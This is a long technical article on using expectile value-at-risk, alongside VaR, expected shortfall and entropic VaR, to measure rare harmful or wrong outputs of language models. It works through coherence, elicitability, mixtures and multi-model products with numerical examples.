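# Expectile value-at-risk as a measure of rare failures in language model outputs

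## Failure indicators and the standard measures of risk

Expectile value-at-risk is a risk measure, a rule that turns a distribution of losses into one number, with larger numbers meaning worse risk. It comes from the mathematics of finance and insurance, where it is an alternative to the better-known value-at-risk and expected shortfall. Risk managers use such measures because an average can hide rare, severe losses. People who test language models have a similar problem, since the outputs that worry them most are usually a tiny share of what a model writes. No published evaluation of a language model appears to have reported expectile value-at-risk, so the case for using it here rests mostly on risk theory and calculation.

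### From single outputs to a failure probability

A judge, either a person or a classifier, marks each output of a language model 1 if it is harmful or wrong and 0 if it is not. This mark is the failure indicator. The failure probability p is the chance that the indicator equals 1 under a stated distribution of prompts and stated sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word.

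Suppose p is one in 100,000. A developer who tests 1,000 outputs then has a 99% chance of seeing no failures, while the same model writing a billion outputs a day would produce about 10,000 failures a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar gap in scale, with hundreds to thousands of queries in a typical evaluation set and billions of queries a day for deployed models. For harms where a single failure would be a disaster, the relevant measure is the chance of at least one failure in n independent outputs, which is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At the same p, that chance is 63% after 100,000 outputs.

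Whether a failure occurs depends on two random draws. A prompt is drawn from everything users might ask, and the model then samples one of the many outputs it could give to that prompt. Jones and colleagues separate the two by fixing a query and asking how often the model's sampled outputs show the unwanted behaviour. They call this the query's elicitation probability; a plainer name is "per-prompt failure rate". Many of the queries they tested had rates below 1% but above zero, including jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) that the model refused on most attempts. The failure probability p is the average of the per-prompt rates over the distribution of prompts.

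That averaging loses information. Suppose one model fails on every prompt at a rate of one in 100,000, while a second fails 1% of the time on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the rest. Both have the same p. If each prompt is new and gets a single output, nobody can use the failure indicators to tell the two models apart. But a user who tries one of the second model's bad prompts 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one failure, compared with 0.1% for any prompt on the first model.

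The value of p depends on the query distribution and the judge as well as on the model's weights. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, but they acknowledge that real deployment queries may be more likely to produce failures. In one of their measures of chemical and biological misuse, an output counted as useful instructions if it contained a chosen keyword. This is easy to check, but a stricter judge could well give a different p for the same outputs.

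In risk theory, a loss is any number assigned to an outcome where larger means worse, such as the money a bank loses or a graded harm score. The failure indicator is a loss that takes only the values 0 and 1. The failure probability p determines its entire distribution, so any risk measure that depends only on the distribution is a function of p.

### Value-at-risk and expected shortfall

Write L for the loss and α for a chosen level, such as 99%. Value-at-risk (VaR) is the smallest loss that L does not exceed with probability at least α:

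VaR(α) = min { x : P(L ≤ x) ≥ α }

Statisticians know this number as a quantile. Expected shortfall (ES), also called conditional value-at-risk or CVaR, is the average loss over the worst 1 − α share of cases. Daouia and Stupfler (2025), in *Risk measures beyond quantiles*, write it as the average of VaR over all levels above α:

ES(α) = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR(u) du, with u running from α to 1

For example, suppose a judge scores ten outputs for harm on a scale with no upper limit. The scores in order are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and each output has a probability of 10%. Eight of the ten score 2 or less and only seven score 1 or less, so VaR at 80% is 2. The worst 20% of cases are the outputs that scored 4 and 10, so ES at 80% is their average, 7. At 85%, the worst 15% is made up of the output that scored 10 and half of the one that scored 4, so ES is (10% × 10 + 5% × 4) / 15% = 8. The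 last two columns of the table repeat the calculation with a score of 100 in place of the 10.

| Level | VaR | ES | VaR, worst score 100 | ES, worst score 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 7 | 2 | 52 |
| 85% | 4 | 8 | 4 | 68 |
| 90% | 4 | 10 | 4 | 100 |

Splitting an output in half guards against a common mistake. The Basel Committee's *The market risk framework in brief* (2019) describes ES as the average of all potential losses exceeding the VaR. On the original list at 85%, VaR is 4 and only one output exceeds it, so this description gives 10, while the formula gives 8. Daouia and Stupfler note that the description and the formula agree when the loss has a continuous distribution. A failure indicator takes only two values, so its ES should be calculated with the formula.

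### Why finance moved towards expected shortfall

One complaint against VaR is that it depends on how often losses pass a threshold and not on how far they pass it. In the table, the worst output became ten times worse and VaR did not change at any of the three levels. A bank whose capital (the money it must hold against losses) depends on VaR could therefore take on a chance of ruin without holding more capital, provided that the chance is small enough to fall beyond the VaR level.

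The other complaint about VaR is that it can penalise diversification. Suppose a loan of £100 has a 3% chance of total default. Its VaR at 95% is zero, because the chance of default is below 5%. For two such loans with independent defaults, the chance that at least one defaults is 1 − 0.97² = 5.91%, which is above 5%, so the pair has a VaR of £100. A single loan of £200 with the same 3% chance of default still has a VaR of zero. Judged by VaR, lending £200 to one borrower therefore looks safer than lending £100 to each of two. ES at 95% is higher for the single large loan (£120) than for the pair (£101.80), as expected.

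*Subadditivity re–examined*, a discussion paper from the Financial Markets Group, concluded from theory and simulation that in most practical applications combining positions does not raise VaR above the sum of the separate figures, and that the possibility of such an increase is not by itself a reason to choose a more complicated measure. That is a fair point about ordinary trading portfolios, but it is less reassuring for all-or-nothing losses like the loans above, and a failure indicator is also all-or-nothing.

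Bank regulators acted mainly on the complaint about severity. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank capital, first proposed replacing VaR with ES for trading risk in its *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012). In a follow-up consultation of the same title (2013), the committee gave VaR's inability to capture "tail risk" as the main reason and settled on ES at 97.5% in place of VaR at 99%. The level had to come down because ES is never smaller than VaR at the same level and is usually larger. The committee considered that ES at 97.5% offered a "broadly similar level of risk capture" to VaR at 99%, with generally more stable model output and often less sensitivity to extreme outliers. The Basel Committee (2016) adopted the change in its final standard.

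For a normal distribution, the two measures are nearly equal: VaR at 99% is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and ES at 97.5% is 2.34. For a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 2, a standard model of very heavy-tailed losses, ES at 97.5% is about 26% higher than VaR at 99%. The new rule therefore requires roughly the same capital when losses are close to normally distributed and more when their tails are heavier, which is presumably its purpose. The 97.5/99 pairing would need to be recalculated for any other kind of loss, including yes/no failures.

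The Basel Committee's current *Internal models approach* requires ES at 97.5% for market risk but keeps VaR at 99% for backtesting, where a bank compares its past forecasts with its actual gains and losses. It also keeps VaR, at 99.9% over one year, for the risk that a borrower or issuer defaults. Default is the closest thing in banking to a failure indicator, but a loss beyond a correct VaR at this level should occur only about once in a thousand years. The committee therefore states that standard backtesting cannot robustly validate such a model, and tells banks to rely more heavily on stress tests, sensitivity analyses and scenario analyses.

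Putting the standard into national law has been slow. Avcioglu (2026) reported in June, in *EU delays new market risk capital rules for banks by 3 years*, that the European Commission had used up the two years of postponement it was allowed. Its temporary adjustments, including a multiplier to offset the effect on bank capital, are to apply for three years from 1 January 2027 unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) reported in May, in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, that the US rule was still a proposal with no deadline.

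### Coherent and elicitable

Two words from this literature recur in any argument about which measure to use. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four properties that a sensible risk measure ought to have, and called a measure coherent if it has all of them. With losses counted as positive numbers, the four are:

- Monotonicity: if one loss is never larger than another, whatever happens, its risk is not larger either.
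- Translation invariance: adding a fixed amount to every loss adds the same amount to the risk.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every loss doubles the risk, and the same goes for any other positive factor.
- Subadditivity: the risk of two losses taken together is never more than the sum of their separate risks.

ES is coherent. VaR is not subadditive, as the two loans show, though it has the other three properties. Subadditivity is also useful outside banking, for example when two models work inside one product and the sum of their failure indicators is the number of failures per request. If the team uses a subadditive risk measure and holds each model to its own limit, the product's risk cannot exceed the sum of the two limits, which VaR does not guarantee.

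A risk measure is elicitable if some scoring rule gives its true value a lower expected score than any other number. (Jones and colleagues' elicitation probability is an unrelated concept.) The mean is the standard example. Suppose an evaluator forecasts a failure rate of x and receives a penalty of (x − outcome)² on every output, where the outcome is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If the true rate is p, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (x − p)², which is smallest only at x = p. When the true rate is 2%, forecasting 1% instead of 2% adds 0.0001 to the expected penalty per output, and forecasting 5% adds 0.0009. Over enough outputs, the better forecast has the lower average penalty, so forecasts can be compared without knowing the true rate.

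That is why Brehmer (2017), in *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management*, treats elicitability as important for comparing methods of estimating risk. VaR is elicitable but not coherent, and the reverse is true of ES. It is debatable how much ES's lack of elicitability matters, since Daouia and Stupfler point out that ES can still be backtested using a scoring rule for ES and VaR reported together. Brehmer describes that pairing as one solution. The other is expectile value-at-risk, which is both coherent and elicitable. It replaces the quantile with an expectile, the value at which the weighted average excess above it balances the weighted average shortfall below it.

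## How expectile value-at-risk is defined and what its asymmetry parameter does

### From squared error to a balance equation

Expectiles began in econometrics. Powell and Newey (1987), in *Asymmetric Least Squares Estimation and Testing*, used them to fit linear regression models and to test whether a model's errors have a constant spread and a symmetric distribution. They found their estimators much simpler to calculate than regression quantiles, which economists already had for such work. Abdous and Remillard also credit Powell and Newey with the name, which combines "expectation" and "quantile".

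The name is a fair description. The mean is the number that minimises the expected squared error. A quantile minimises the expected absolute error when errors on the two sides carry different weights. An expectile takes the squares from the mean and the unequal weights from the quantile. Write (z)+ for z when z is positive and for 0 otherwise, and write E for an average over the whole distribution. The expectile of a loss L is the number x that minimises

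S(x) = τ × E[((L − x)+)²] + (1 − τ) × E[((x − L)+)²]

The asymmetry parameter τ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on outcomes above x, and outcomes below x get the weight 1 − τ. Expectile value-at-risk (expectile VaR) is the expectile of the loss when τ is at least one half.

The balance between excess and shortfall follows from this definition in three steps.

1. Take a single outcome. If L is above x, its penalty is τ(L − x)², which changes with x at the rate −2τ(L − x). If L is below x, its penalty is (1 − τ)(x − L)², which changes at the rate 2(1 − τ)(x − L). Both rates are zero when L equals x, so the penalty has no corner there.
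2. Average over all outcomes. The slope of S at x is −2τ × E[(L − x)+] + 2(1 − τ) × E[(x − L)+].
3. The slope is zero at the minimum. Call that point e, set the slope to zero and divide by 2:

τ × E[(L − e)+] = (1 − τ) × E[(e − L)+]

Raising e shrinks the excess on the left and increases the shortfall on the right, so only one value of e can balance them.

Quantiles lack this guarantee. Bellini, Klar and colleagues (2014) point out in *Generalized quantiles as risk measures* that a quantile in general satisfies only a pair of inequalities, while an expectile always solves an equation, even if the distribution has jumps. The distribution of a failure indicator has only jumps, because the indicator is either 0 or 1. If it equals 1 exactly 1% of the time, every number from 0 to 1 is a 99% quantile, and VaR is 0 only because it is defined as the smallest of them.

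Bellini (2019), in *Financial applications of expectiles*, prefers to define expectiles by the balance equation rather than the squared-error formula. The equation requires only a finite mean, while the formula requires a finite variance, which some very heavy-tailed losses do not have. For a loss between 0 and 1, the two definitions agree.

### A worked example

Suppose a judge scores ten outputs for harm. Eight score 0, one scores 1 and one scores 5, and each has a probability of 10%. Let τ be 0.9, and guess that e lies between 1 and 5. Only the output that scored 5 is then above e. The probability of 10% appears on both sides of the balance equation and cancels, which leaves

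0.9 × (5 − e) = 0.1 × (8e + (e − 1))

Multiplying by ten gives 45 − 9e = 9e − 1, so e = 46/18, or about 2.56. This is between 1 and 5, so the guess was right.

If the worst score is 10 instead of 5, the same steps give e = 91/18, or about 5.06, so expectile VaR nearly doubles. ES at 90% equals the worst score, so it doubles from 5 to 10. VaR at 90% stays at 1, because nine of the ten outputs score 1 or less.

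Bellini and colleagues show a quicker way to get the same answer: an expectile is a weighted mean in which each outcome above the expectile counts τ/(1 − τ) times as much as each outcome below it. Here that ratio is 9, so the expectile is (8 × 0 + 1 + 9 × 5) / (8 + 1 + 9) = 46/18. This calculation requires knowing which outcomes lie above the expectile. To find them, one can start from the ordinary mean, give the extra weight to the outcomes above it, recalculate, and repeat until the same outcomes lie above the new value. In the example, the mean is 0.6, the next value is 54/26 (about 2.08), and the one after that is 46/18. The calculation stops there because the outcome of 5 is the only one above either of the last two values.

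Kuan, Yeh and Hsu showed the same difference from VaR by simulation in *Assessing Value at Risk with CARE, the Conditional AutoRegressive Expectile Models*. They drew samples of 1,000 returns in which each return had a 1% chance of coming from a catastrophic distribution, and they moved the centre of that distribution from a loss of 1 to a loss of 50. VaR at 95% stayed constant because the catastrophes were too rare to affect it. The matching expectile and the average loss beyond VaR both rose with the size of the catastrophe, but the average loss was much larger than the expectile.

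Expectile VaR also depends on the mild outcomes, unlike VaR and ES at high levels. If the eight harmless outputs scored 0.5 instead of 0, expectile VaR would rise from 2.56 to 50/18, or 2.78, while VaR and ES at 90% would stay at 1 and 5. Bellini lists this dependence on the whole distribution among critics' main objections to expectiles. The objection is somewhat valid for language models, because a developer could lower the measure by improving ordinary outputs without improving the worst ones. With a yes/no failure indicator, however, there are no mild outcomes to improve.

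### The asymmetry parameter and the weight ratio

The weight ratio k is τ divided by 1 − τ. It is 9 when τ is 0.9, 99 when τ is 0.99 and 999 when τ is 0.999. Dividing the balance equation by 1 − τ gives

k × E[(L − e)+] = E[(e − L)+]

so one unit of excess counts as much as k units of shortfall. The average shortfall also equals e − E[L] + E[(L − e)+], because e − L is always the shortfall minus the excess. Substituting this into the equation gives another useful form:

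e = E[L] + (k − 1) × E[(L − e)+]

Expectile VaR is therefore the mean loss plus an extra amount for losses above the expectile VaR itself. In the example, this extra amount is 8 × 0.244 ≈ 1.96, and adding it to the mean of 0.6 gives 2.56.

When τ is one half, k is 1, so excess and shortfall get equal weight and expectile VaR equals the mean. As τ approaches 1, k grows without limit and expectile VaR approaches the worst possible outcome. Values of τ below one half give excess less weight than shortfall and produce a number below the mean, which is of little use for measuring rare harm.

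The table gives the three measures for the ten outputs (with a worst score of 5) at several levels. For expectile VaR, the level is τ.

| Level | Weight ratio k | Expectile VaR | VaR | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1.33 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.56 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 3.43 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.59 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 4.96 | 5 | 5 |

VaR jumps from 1 to 5 when the level passes 90%, and ES stops rising once it reaches the worst score. Expectile VaR keeps rising smoothly toward the worst score without reaching it.

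In finance, k has a more concrete interpretation. As summarised in *Estimation risk in conditional expectiles* (Fernandes, Henriques and Mendes, 2026), *Risk management with expectiles* (Bellini and Di Bernardino, 2017) interprets expectile value-at-risk as the amount of capital to add to a position so that its expected gains are sufficiently large relative to its expected losses. The ratio of expected gains to expected losses is called the gain–loss ratio.

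Suppose the scores in the example are costs in thousands of pounds, and a firm sets aside £2,556 for each output. Averaged over all outputs, the surplus is £2,200 and the shortfall is £244, a ratio of 9. With a smaller reserve, the ratio would be below 9.

VaR can be read in a similar way, using probabilities. If the firm sets aside £1,000, its VaR at 90%, the reserve is enough 90% of the time and too small 10% of the time, so the ratio is again 9. Teruzzi (2023), in *Tail Risk and Systemic Risk Estimation of Cryptocurrencies*, compares the two conditions to answer critics who say that expectiles have no economic interpretation.

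Kuan and colleagues apply the idea to the margin that a futures clearing house demands from traders. Too little margin exposes the clearing house to losses, and too much ties up the traders' money. They interpret the expectile's level as the share of the total expected cost that comes from too little margin, and call it an index of "prudentiality". In the firm's case, that share is 244/2,444, or 10%, which is 1 − τ.

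Capital can cover harm only when the harm has a monetary cost, such as compensation or the cost of handling an incident, so the capital interpretation applies to language models only in those cases. Otherwise, k reflects an evaluator's judgement about how much more excess matters than shortfall, and the definition does not determine its value.

### Equal levels are not equally strict

The parameter τ is the average shortfall below the expectile divided by the average distance from the expectile in either direction. So τ = 0.99 does not mean "the worst 1% of cases", which is what 99% means for VaR and ES. In the example, expectile VaR at 0.9 is 2.56. The distances from it to the nine lower outputs add up to 22, and the distance to the highest is 2.44, so the lower outputs account for 90% of the total distance. They also make up 90% of the outputs, but only by coincidence. At τ = 0.99, the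 same nine outputs account for 99% of the total distance.

For a normal distribution, Bellini places the τ = 0.95 expectile 1.14 standard deviations from the mean, compared with 1.64 for VaR at 95%. ES at 95% is 2.06. A developer who replaced VaR with expectile VaR at the same level would therefore have a much more lenient test, at least for normally distributed losses.

Kuan and colleagues used simulation to find the level at which VaR equals a given expectile. The next table restates some of their results for losses. Student's t is a bell-shaped distribution with heavier tails than the normal, and its tails get heavier as the degrees of freedom decrease.

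| τ | Uniform | Normal | Student's t, 5 degrees of freedom | Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 75.0% | 80.5% | 83.4% | 85.5% |
| 0.95 | 81.4% | 87.4% | 90.0% | 91.5% |
| 0.99 | 90.8% | 95.7% | 97.0% | 97.6% |

For normally distributed losses, expectile VaR at 0.99 is only as strict as VaR at 95.7%. τ must be about 0.99855 to match VaR at 99%, a figure Fernandes and colleagues take from earlier work. This raises the weight ratio from 99 to about 690. The same τ roughly matches the Basel Committee's ES at 97.5%.

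The matching level of VaR rises as the tails get heavier, and with heavy enough tails expectile VaR exceeds VaR at the same level. Bellini and colleagues proved this for losses with a Pareto-like tail, where the chance of a loss above x falls roughly in proportion to x to the power −β. At high enough levels, expectile VaR is lower than VaR at the same level if β is above 2, and higher if β is between 1 and 2, where the variance is infinite. They also cite a distribution with β = 2, found by Roger Koenker, for which the two are equal at every level.

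Fernandes and colleagues state that, at any level above one half, the expectile is below both VaR and ES at the same level, regardless of tail thickness. This cannot be right for VaR, because it conflicts with the theorem for infinite variance and with the ten scored outputs, where expectile VaR at 0.9 is 2.56 and VaR is 1.

Teruzzi gives a rule for matching expectiles to VaR when losses have heavy tails, which becomes accurate at very high levels. The expectile at τ matches VaR at level α when 1 − τ is (1 − α)/(β − 1), where β is the tail exponent. He estimated tail exponents of about 2.5 for daily losses on Bitcoin, Ethereum and Litecoin. With that exponent, the τ that matches VaR at 99% is about 0.9933, well below the 0.99855 for a normal distribution. Measuring losses as the negative logarithm of the daily price ratio, he estimated Bitcoin's VaR at level 0.999657 to be 0.495 and its expectile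 at the same level to be 0.389 or 0.421, depending on the method. The confidence intervals are wide and overlap.

Kuan and colleagues see the lack of a fixed match between τ and tail probability as an advantage. They compare two investments that both have a 95% VaR of 1 but have worst possible losses of 2 and 3. A loss of 1 is the expectile of the safer investment at a τ of about 0.99, and of the riskier one at about 0.97. At any single τ in this range, expectile VaR is higher for the riskier investment. They therefore call their measure a "flexible" VaR, because its tail probability depends on the distribution.

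For a failure indicator, an evaluator cannot choose τ by matching expectile VaR to VaR, because VaR is always 0 or 1, whereas expectile VaR lies strictly between 0 and 1 whenever the failure probability does.

### Losses and financial positions

Published formulas for expectile VaR come in two forms that look contradictory. *Relative Bound and Asymptotic Comparison of Expectile with Respect to Expected Shortfall* (2019) applies the expectile to a loss and uses levels of one half or higher, as the definition here does. Much of the finance literature starts from a position Y, where positive numbers are gains. Bellini's slides, for example, define expectile VaR as minus the expectile of Y, with a level below one half.

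The position and loss forms give the same number because, as Bellini and colleagues prove, the expectile of a variable at level τ is minus the expectile of its negative at level 1 − τ. Replacing Y with −L and τ with 1 − τ therefore turns a formula for positions into one for losses. For example, expectile VaR at 1% on a position equals expectile VaR at τ = 0.99 on the loss.

The same conversion explains why *On a robust risk measurement approach for capital determination errors minimization* (2017) reports that the measure is coherent for levels up to one half, while Bellini and colleagues report that it is coherent for levels of one half and above. Both papers describe the cautious side of the distribution.

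Mixing the conventions can produce a badly misleading figure. For the ten scored outputs, expectile VaR at τ = 0.9 is 2.56. Applying a level of 0.1 from a finance paper directly to the scores would give 0.08, which is less than the mean.

### Similar names for different measures

Kuan and colleagues, Bellini and Di Bernardino, and *Quantum Risk Analysis* (2022) all shorten expectile-based VaR to EVaR and use the expectile itself as the measure of risk. Brehmer writes "Expectile Value at Risk" in full, which is safer because EVaR has other meanings.

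Statisticians also use expectiles to estimate ordinary VaR, which can cause confusion. Every expectile of a continuous distribution is also a quantile at some other level, so a forecaster can find the τ at which 5% of losses exceed the expectile and report that expectile as an estimate of VaR at 95%. Kuan and colleagues note that in 2008 James Taylor proposed estimating VaR from expectiles, without defining a new risk measure.

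Using expectiles to forecast ordinary VaR is easily confused with using the expectile itself as a risk measure. *Quantitative Risk Management in Volatile Markets with an Expectile-Based Framework* (2025), a study of the FTSE index, calls its model EVaR and supports it with a violation rate of 5.0%, meaning that losses exceeded the forecast on 5% of occasions. That is the right target for VaR at 95%. If losses were normally distributed, they would exceed a correct expectile VaR at τ = 0.95 about 12.6% of the time, so a violation rate of 5% would count against the model as a forecast of expectile VaR. The result is evidence about a way of forecasting ordinary VaR and has little bearing on whether the expectile is a good risk measure.

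The other common meaning of EVaR is entropic value-at-risk, which has nothing to do with expectiles. Ahmadi-Javid (2012), in *Entropic Value-at-Risk*, introduced it as the tightest upper bound on VaR and ES that the Chernoff inequality can provide. This inequality limits the chance of a large loss by using an average of exponentials. For any positive number t,

P(L ≥ a) ≤ E[exp(tL)] / exp(ta)

Setting the right side equal to 1 − α and solving for a gives a bound on VaR at level α. Each t gives a different bound, and entropic value-at-risk is the lowest of them. Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler (2017), in *An Analytical Study of Norms and Banach Spaces*, write it as

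entropic value-at-risk = the lowest value, over all t > 0, of (1/t) × ln( E[exp(tL)] / (1 − α) )

The two measures can differ enormously for rare failures. Take a failure indicator with p = 0.001 and a level of 0.99. For expectile VaR, the average excess over e is 0.001 × (1 − e) and the average shortfall is 0.999 × e, so the balance equation is

0.99 × 0.001 × (1 − e) = 0.01 × 0.999 × e

which gives e = 0.00099/0.01098, or about 0.09.

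For entropic value-at-risk, the average of exp(tL) is 0.999 + 0.001 × exp(t), and dividing by 1 − α multiplies it by 100. The quantity to minimise is therefore

(1/t) × ln( 100 × (0.999 + 0.001 × exp(t)) )

The quantity minimized over t to get entropic value-at-risk is 0.95 at t = 5, 0.75 at t = 8 and 0.81 at t = 12. The minimum is close to t = 8, so entropic value-at-risk is about 0.75, more than eight times expectile VaR for the same model at the same nominal level. ES is 0.1 and VaR is 0. Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler show that entropic value-at-risk is never below ES at the same level. Their results also imply that it reaches its maximum of 1 once the failure probability reaches 1%, where expectile VaR at 0.99 is exactly one half.

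## What the theorems establish, and what they leave open

Expectile VaR is both coherent and elicitable. The main theorem about it is that, among law-invariant risk measures (those that depend only on the distribution of the loss), only expectiles with τ of at least one half have both properties. These include the mean, which is the expectile at τ = 0.5.

### The conditions of the theorem

Ziegel (2013) proved the theorem in *Coherence and elicitability* for bounded losses on a probability space without atoms. The no-atoms condition is hardly a restriction, since it requires only that one could draw a continuous random number. Ziegel counts profits as positive, so τ is at most one half in her version.

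Law invariance restricts the choice more. Suppose a developer reports the highest average harm score across five named attack scenarios. This measure is coherent, but the theorem does not cover it because it depends on which outputs came from which scenario as well as on the distribution of scores. Law-invariant measures are attractive because an analyst can estimate them from observed losses, without extra information such as stress scenarios, as Emmer, Kratz and Tasche point out in *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013).

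The theorem also requires the measure to be elicitable for a wide enough class of losses. Ziegel's proof uses losses with two possible values, which can be any numbers, and mixtures of such losses. A single failure indicator takes only the values 0 and 1, so the theorem does not by itself show that expectile VaR has an advantage for that kind of loss.

Several people reached the result at about the same time. *Multivariate extensions of expectiles risk measures* (2016) credits it to Bellini and Bignozzi (2015). Ziegel notes that Weber had characterised the same measures in 2006 under extra regularity conditions, without connecting them to the expectiles that statisticians already used. *Risk Measures with the CxLS property* (Delbaen, Bellini and colleagues, 2014) confirmed the theorem as part of a more general one.

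### Why mixtures matter

The proofs depend on how a risk measure treats mixtures. Suppose two sources of prompts have the same risk, and a coin flip decides which source each prompt comes from. If the measure is elicitable, the combined traffic must also have that risk, because a forecast's expected penalty on the combined traffic is the average of its expected penalties on the two sources. A forecast that minimises both therefore minimises the average. This mixture property is called having convex level sets, and *Lambda-quantiles under the microscope* (2026) traces it to Osband's work in 1985.

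ES does not satisfy it. Suppose every output from source A scores 1 for harm, while 10% of outputs from source B score 2 and the rest score 0. ES at 80% is 1 for source A. For source B it is (10% × 2 + 10% × 0) / 20%, which is also 1. In an equal mixture of the two, 5% of outputs score 2, 50% score 1 and 45% score 0, so ES is (5% × 2 + 15% × 1) / 20% = 1.25. A scoring rule for ES would have to give a forecast of 1 the best expected score on each source. That forecast would then also get the best expected score on the mixture, where ES is 1.25, so no such rule can exist.

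Expectile VaR at τ = 0.9 is also 1 for both sources and for their mixture. The average excess over 1 is 5% and the average shortfall is 45%, and they balance because the excess is weighted nine times as heavily. VaR meets the condition too, because the share of the mixture's outputs at or below any score is the average of the shares in the two sources.

Gneiting proved in 2011 that ES is not elicitable. Ziegel extended this to all spectral risk measures except the mean. A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of VaR at different levels, with weights that never fall as the level rises, and ES is the case with equal weights above α and none below. An unsuitable scoring rule can make skilful forecasts score worse than forecasts that assume no change, as happened in a simulation by Gneiting that Ziegel cites.

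A measure can meet the mixture condition without being elicitable. The worst possible loss is coherent and meets the condition, but Ziegel shows that no scoring rule works for it. A loss of 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise illustrates her argument. If a model never fails, its worst loss is 0, so forecasting 0 must get a lower penalty than forecasting 1. If it ever fails, even once in a billion outputs, its worst loss is 1, so forecasting 1 must get the lower expected penalty. But as the failure probability approaches zero, the contribution of failures to the expected penalty disappears, so the two requirements contradict each other.

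To show that only expectiles remain, Ziegel starts with losses that take two values. Coherence makes the risk of such a loss a weighted average of the two values. The mixture condition then requires the ratio of the worse value's weight to the other value's weight to be k times the worse value's odds, with the same k for every probability. For example, if the worse value has a probability of 0.8%, its odds are 1 to 124. With k = 99, the weights are in the ratio 99 to 124, so the worse value gets a weight of 99/223, or about 0.444. Ziegel then shows that any coherent measure with this property is the expectile with weight ratio k.

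The conclusion depends heavily on positive homogeneity, the axiom that doubling every loss doubles the risk. Delbaen and colleagues studied the wider group of convex risk measures, which need not have this property. They found that a law-invariant convex measure with convex level sets must be a kind of shortfall risk measure, meaning the smallest amount m for which

E[ℓ(L − m)] ≤ 0

where ℓ is an increasing convex function. Expectile VaR results when ℓ(x) is τx for positive x and (1 − τ)x for negative x. But other choices also work. With ℓ(x) = exp(x) − 1, the measure is ln E[exp(L)], and this is elicitable because it minimises the expected value of exp(L − x) + x.

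For a failure probability of 0.8%, this exponential measure is 0.014 if a failure scores 1 and 0.050 if it scores 2, so doubling the score more than triples the measure. This is a flaw if the scale of the harm scores is arbitrary. But if a harm twice as large is more than twice as bad, an evaluator could want this behavior, and expectile VaR would then no longer be the only choice.

### Two models in one product

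The VaR of a pair of models can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs, just as it can for a pair of loans. Suppose a product sends each request to two models, each of which fails 0.8% of the time. If the models fail independently, the chance of no failures is 0.992² = 98.4064%, the chance of exactly one is 1.5872%, and the chance of two is 0.0064%.

At a level of 99%, VaR is 0 for each model, because each succeeds 99.2% of the time. For the sum of the two failure indicators it is 1, because the chance of no failures is below 99%. ES is 0.008/0.01 = 0.8 for each model, and for the sum it is

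(0.0064% × 2 + 0.9936% × 1) / 1% = 1.0064

For expectile VaR of the sum, the balance equation with k = 99 is

99 × [0.015872 × (1 − e) + 0.000064 × (2 − e)] = 0.984064 × e

which gives e ≈ 0.618. The last column of the table shows what happens if the two models always fail on the same requests.

| Measure at 0.99 | One model | Sum, independent failures | Sum, simultaneous failures |
|---|---|---|---|
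| VaR | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Expectile VaR | 0.444 | 0.618 | 0.888 |
| ES | 0.8 | 1.006 | 1.6 |

A safety team that required a VaR of 0 would approve each model on its own but reject the product if the models failed independently. If the models always failed together, the team would approve the product, even though using two models would then give no protection. Expectile VaR and ES more sensibly rank the product as riskier when the models always fail together.

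With two independent models, VaR fails to be subadditive only at levels between about 98.4% and 99.2%. With ten such models, the range starts at about 92.3%.

Emmer and colleagues, like *Subadditivity re–examined*, consider this a minor problem in many practical applications, as long as the losses have finite variance. They cite results for elliptical distributions, which include the normal, and, at very high levels, for independent losses with Pareto-like tails. A failure indicator has finite variance but is neither elliptical nor heavy-tailed, so these results do not cover it.

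### Scoring value-at-risk and expected shortfall together

The uniqueness theorem concerns measures that forecasters report as a single number. In 2013, Ziegel left open whether a scoring rule could assess VaR and ES as a pair. Brehmer reports that Fissler and Ziegel later proved that VaR and ES at the same level are jointly elicitable, which means that some scoring rule gives the true pair a lower expected penalty than any other pair.

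A formula in Drapeau and Tadese (2019), *Relative Bound and Asymptotic Comparison of Expectile with Respect to Expected Shortfall*, helps to explain why:

ES(α) = the lowest value, over all m, of m + E[(L − m)+] / (1 − α)

VaR is a value of m that achieves this minimum, and ES is the minimum itself. For one model in the example, the expression is 0.8 at m = 0 and 1 at m = 1, so VaR is 0 and ES is 0.8. Once m is fixed, the expression is an ordinary average, and averages are elicitable. Similarly, the variance is not elicitable alone, but it is the minimum expected squared error, which the mean achieves. Brehmer notes that the mean and variance are jointly elicitable.

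Emmer and colleagues had proposed a simpler two-step method that first forecasts VaR and then, treating that forecast as fixed, scores ES as the average of the losses at or above it. They proved that this works for continuous distributions, but it does not work for failure indicators. In the example, VaR is 0, so the method averages all the losses and gives the failure probability, 0.008, instead of the ES, 0.8.

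Joint elicitability greatly weakens the case against ES, since evaluators can rank ES forecasts if every forecaster also reports VaR. The remaining advantage of expectile VaR is that forecasters have to report only one number.

There is some disagreement about whether backtesting requires an elicitable measure, but the two positions described here are compatible. According to Emmer and colleagues, Acerbi and Székely argue that elicitability matters when comparing forecasting methods but not when testing a single method. Ziegel accepts that an analyst can backtest one ES method under fixed assumptions, but warns against using the test statistics to rank methods. A developer can therefore check whether one forecast is acceptable without elicitability, but needs a suitable scoring rule to choose between two forecasts.

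### A worst case over reweightings

Delbaen (2013), in *A Remark on the Structure of Expectiles*, describes expectiles by their dual representation, which makes their coherence easier to see. Each possible case gets a positive weight, and the weights average 1 under the original probabilities. Expectile VaR is the highest possible weighted mean loss when no case has more than k times the weight of any other.

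For a model with a failure probability of 0.8% and k = 99, the worst-case weights are 55.5 for each failure and 0.56 for each success. The weighted mean is 0.008 × 55.5 = 0.444, as before.

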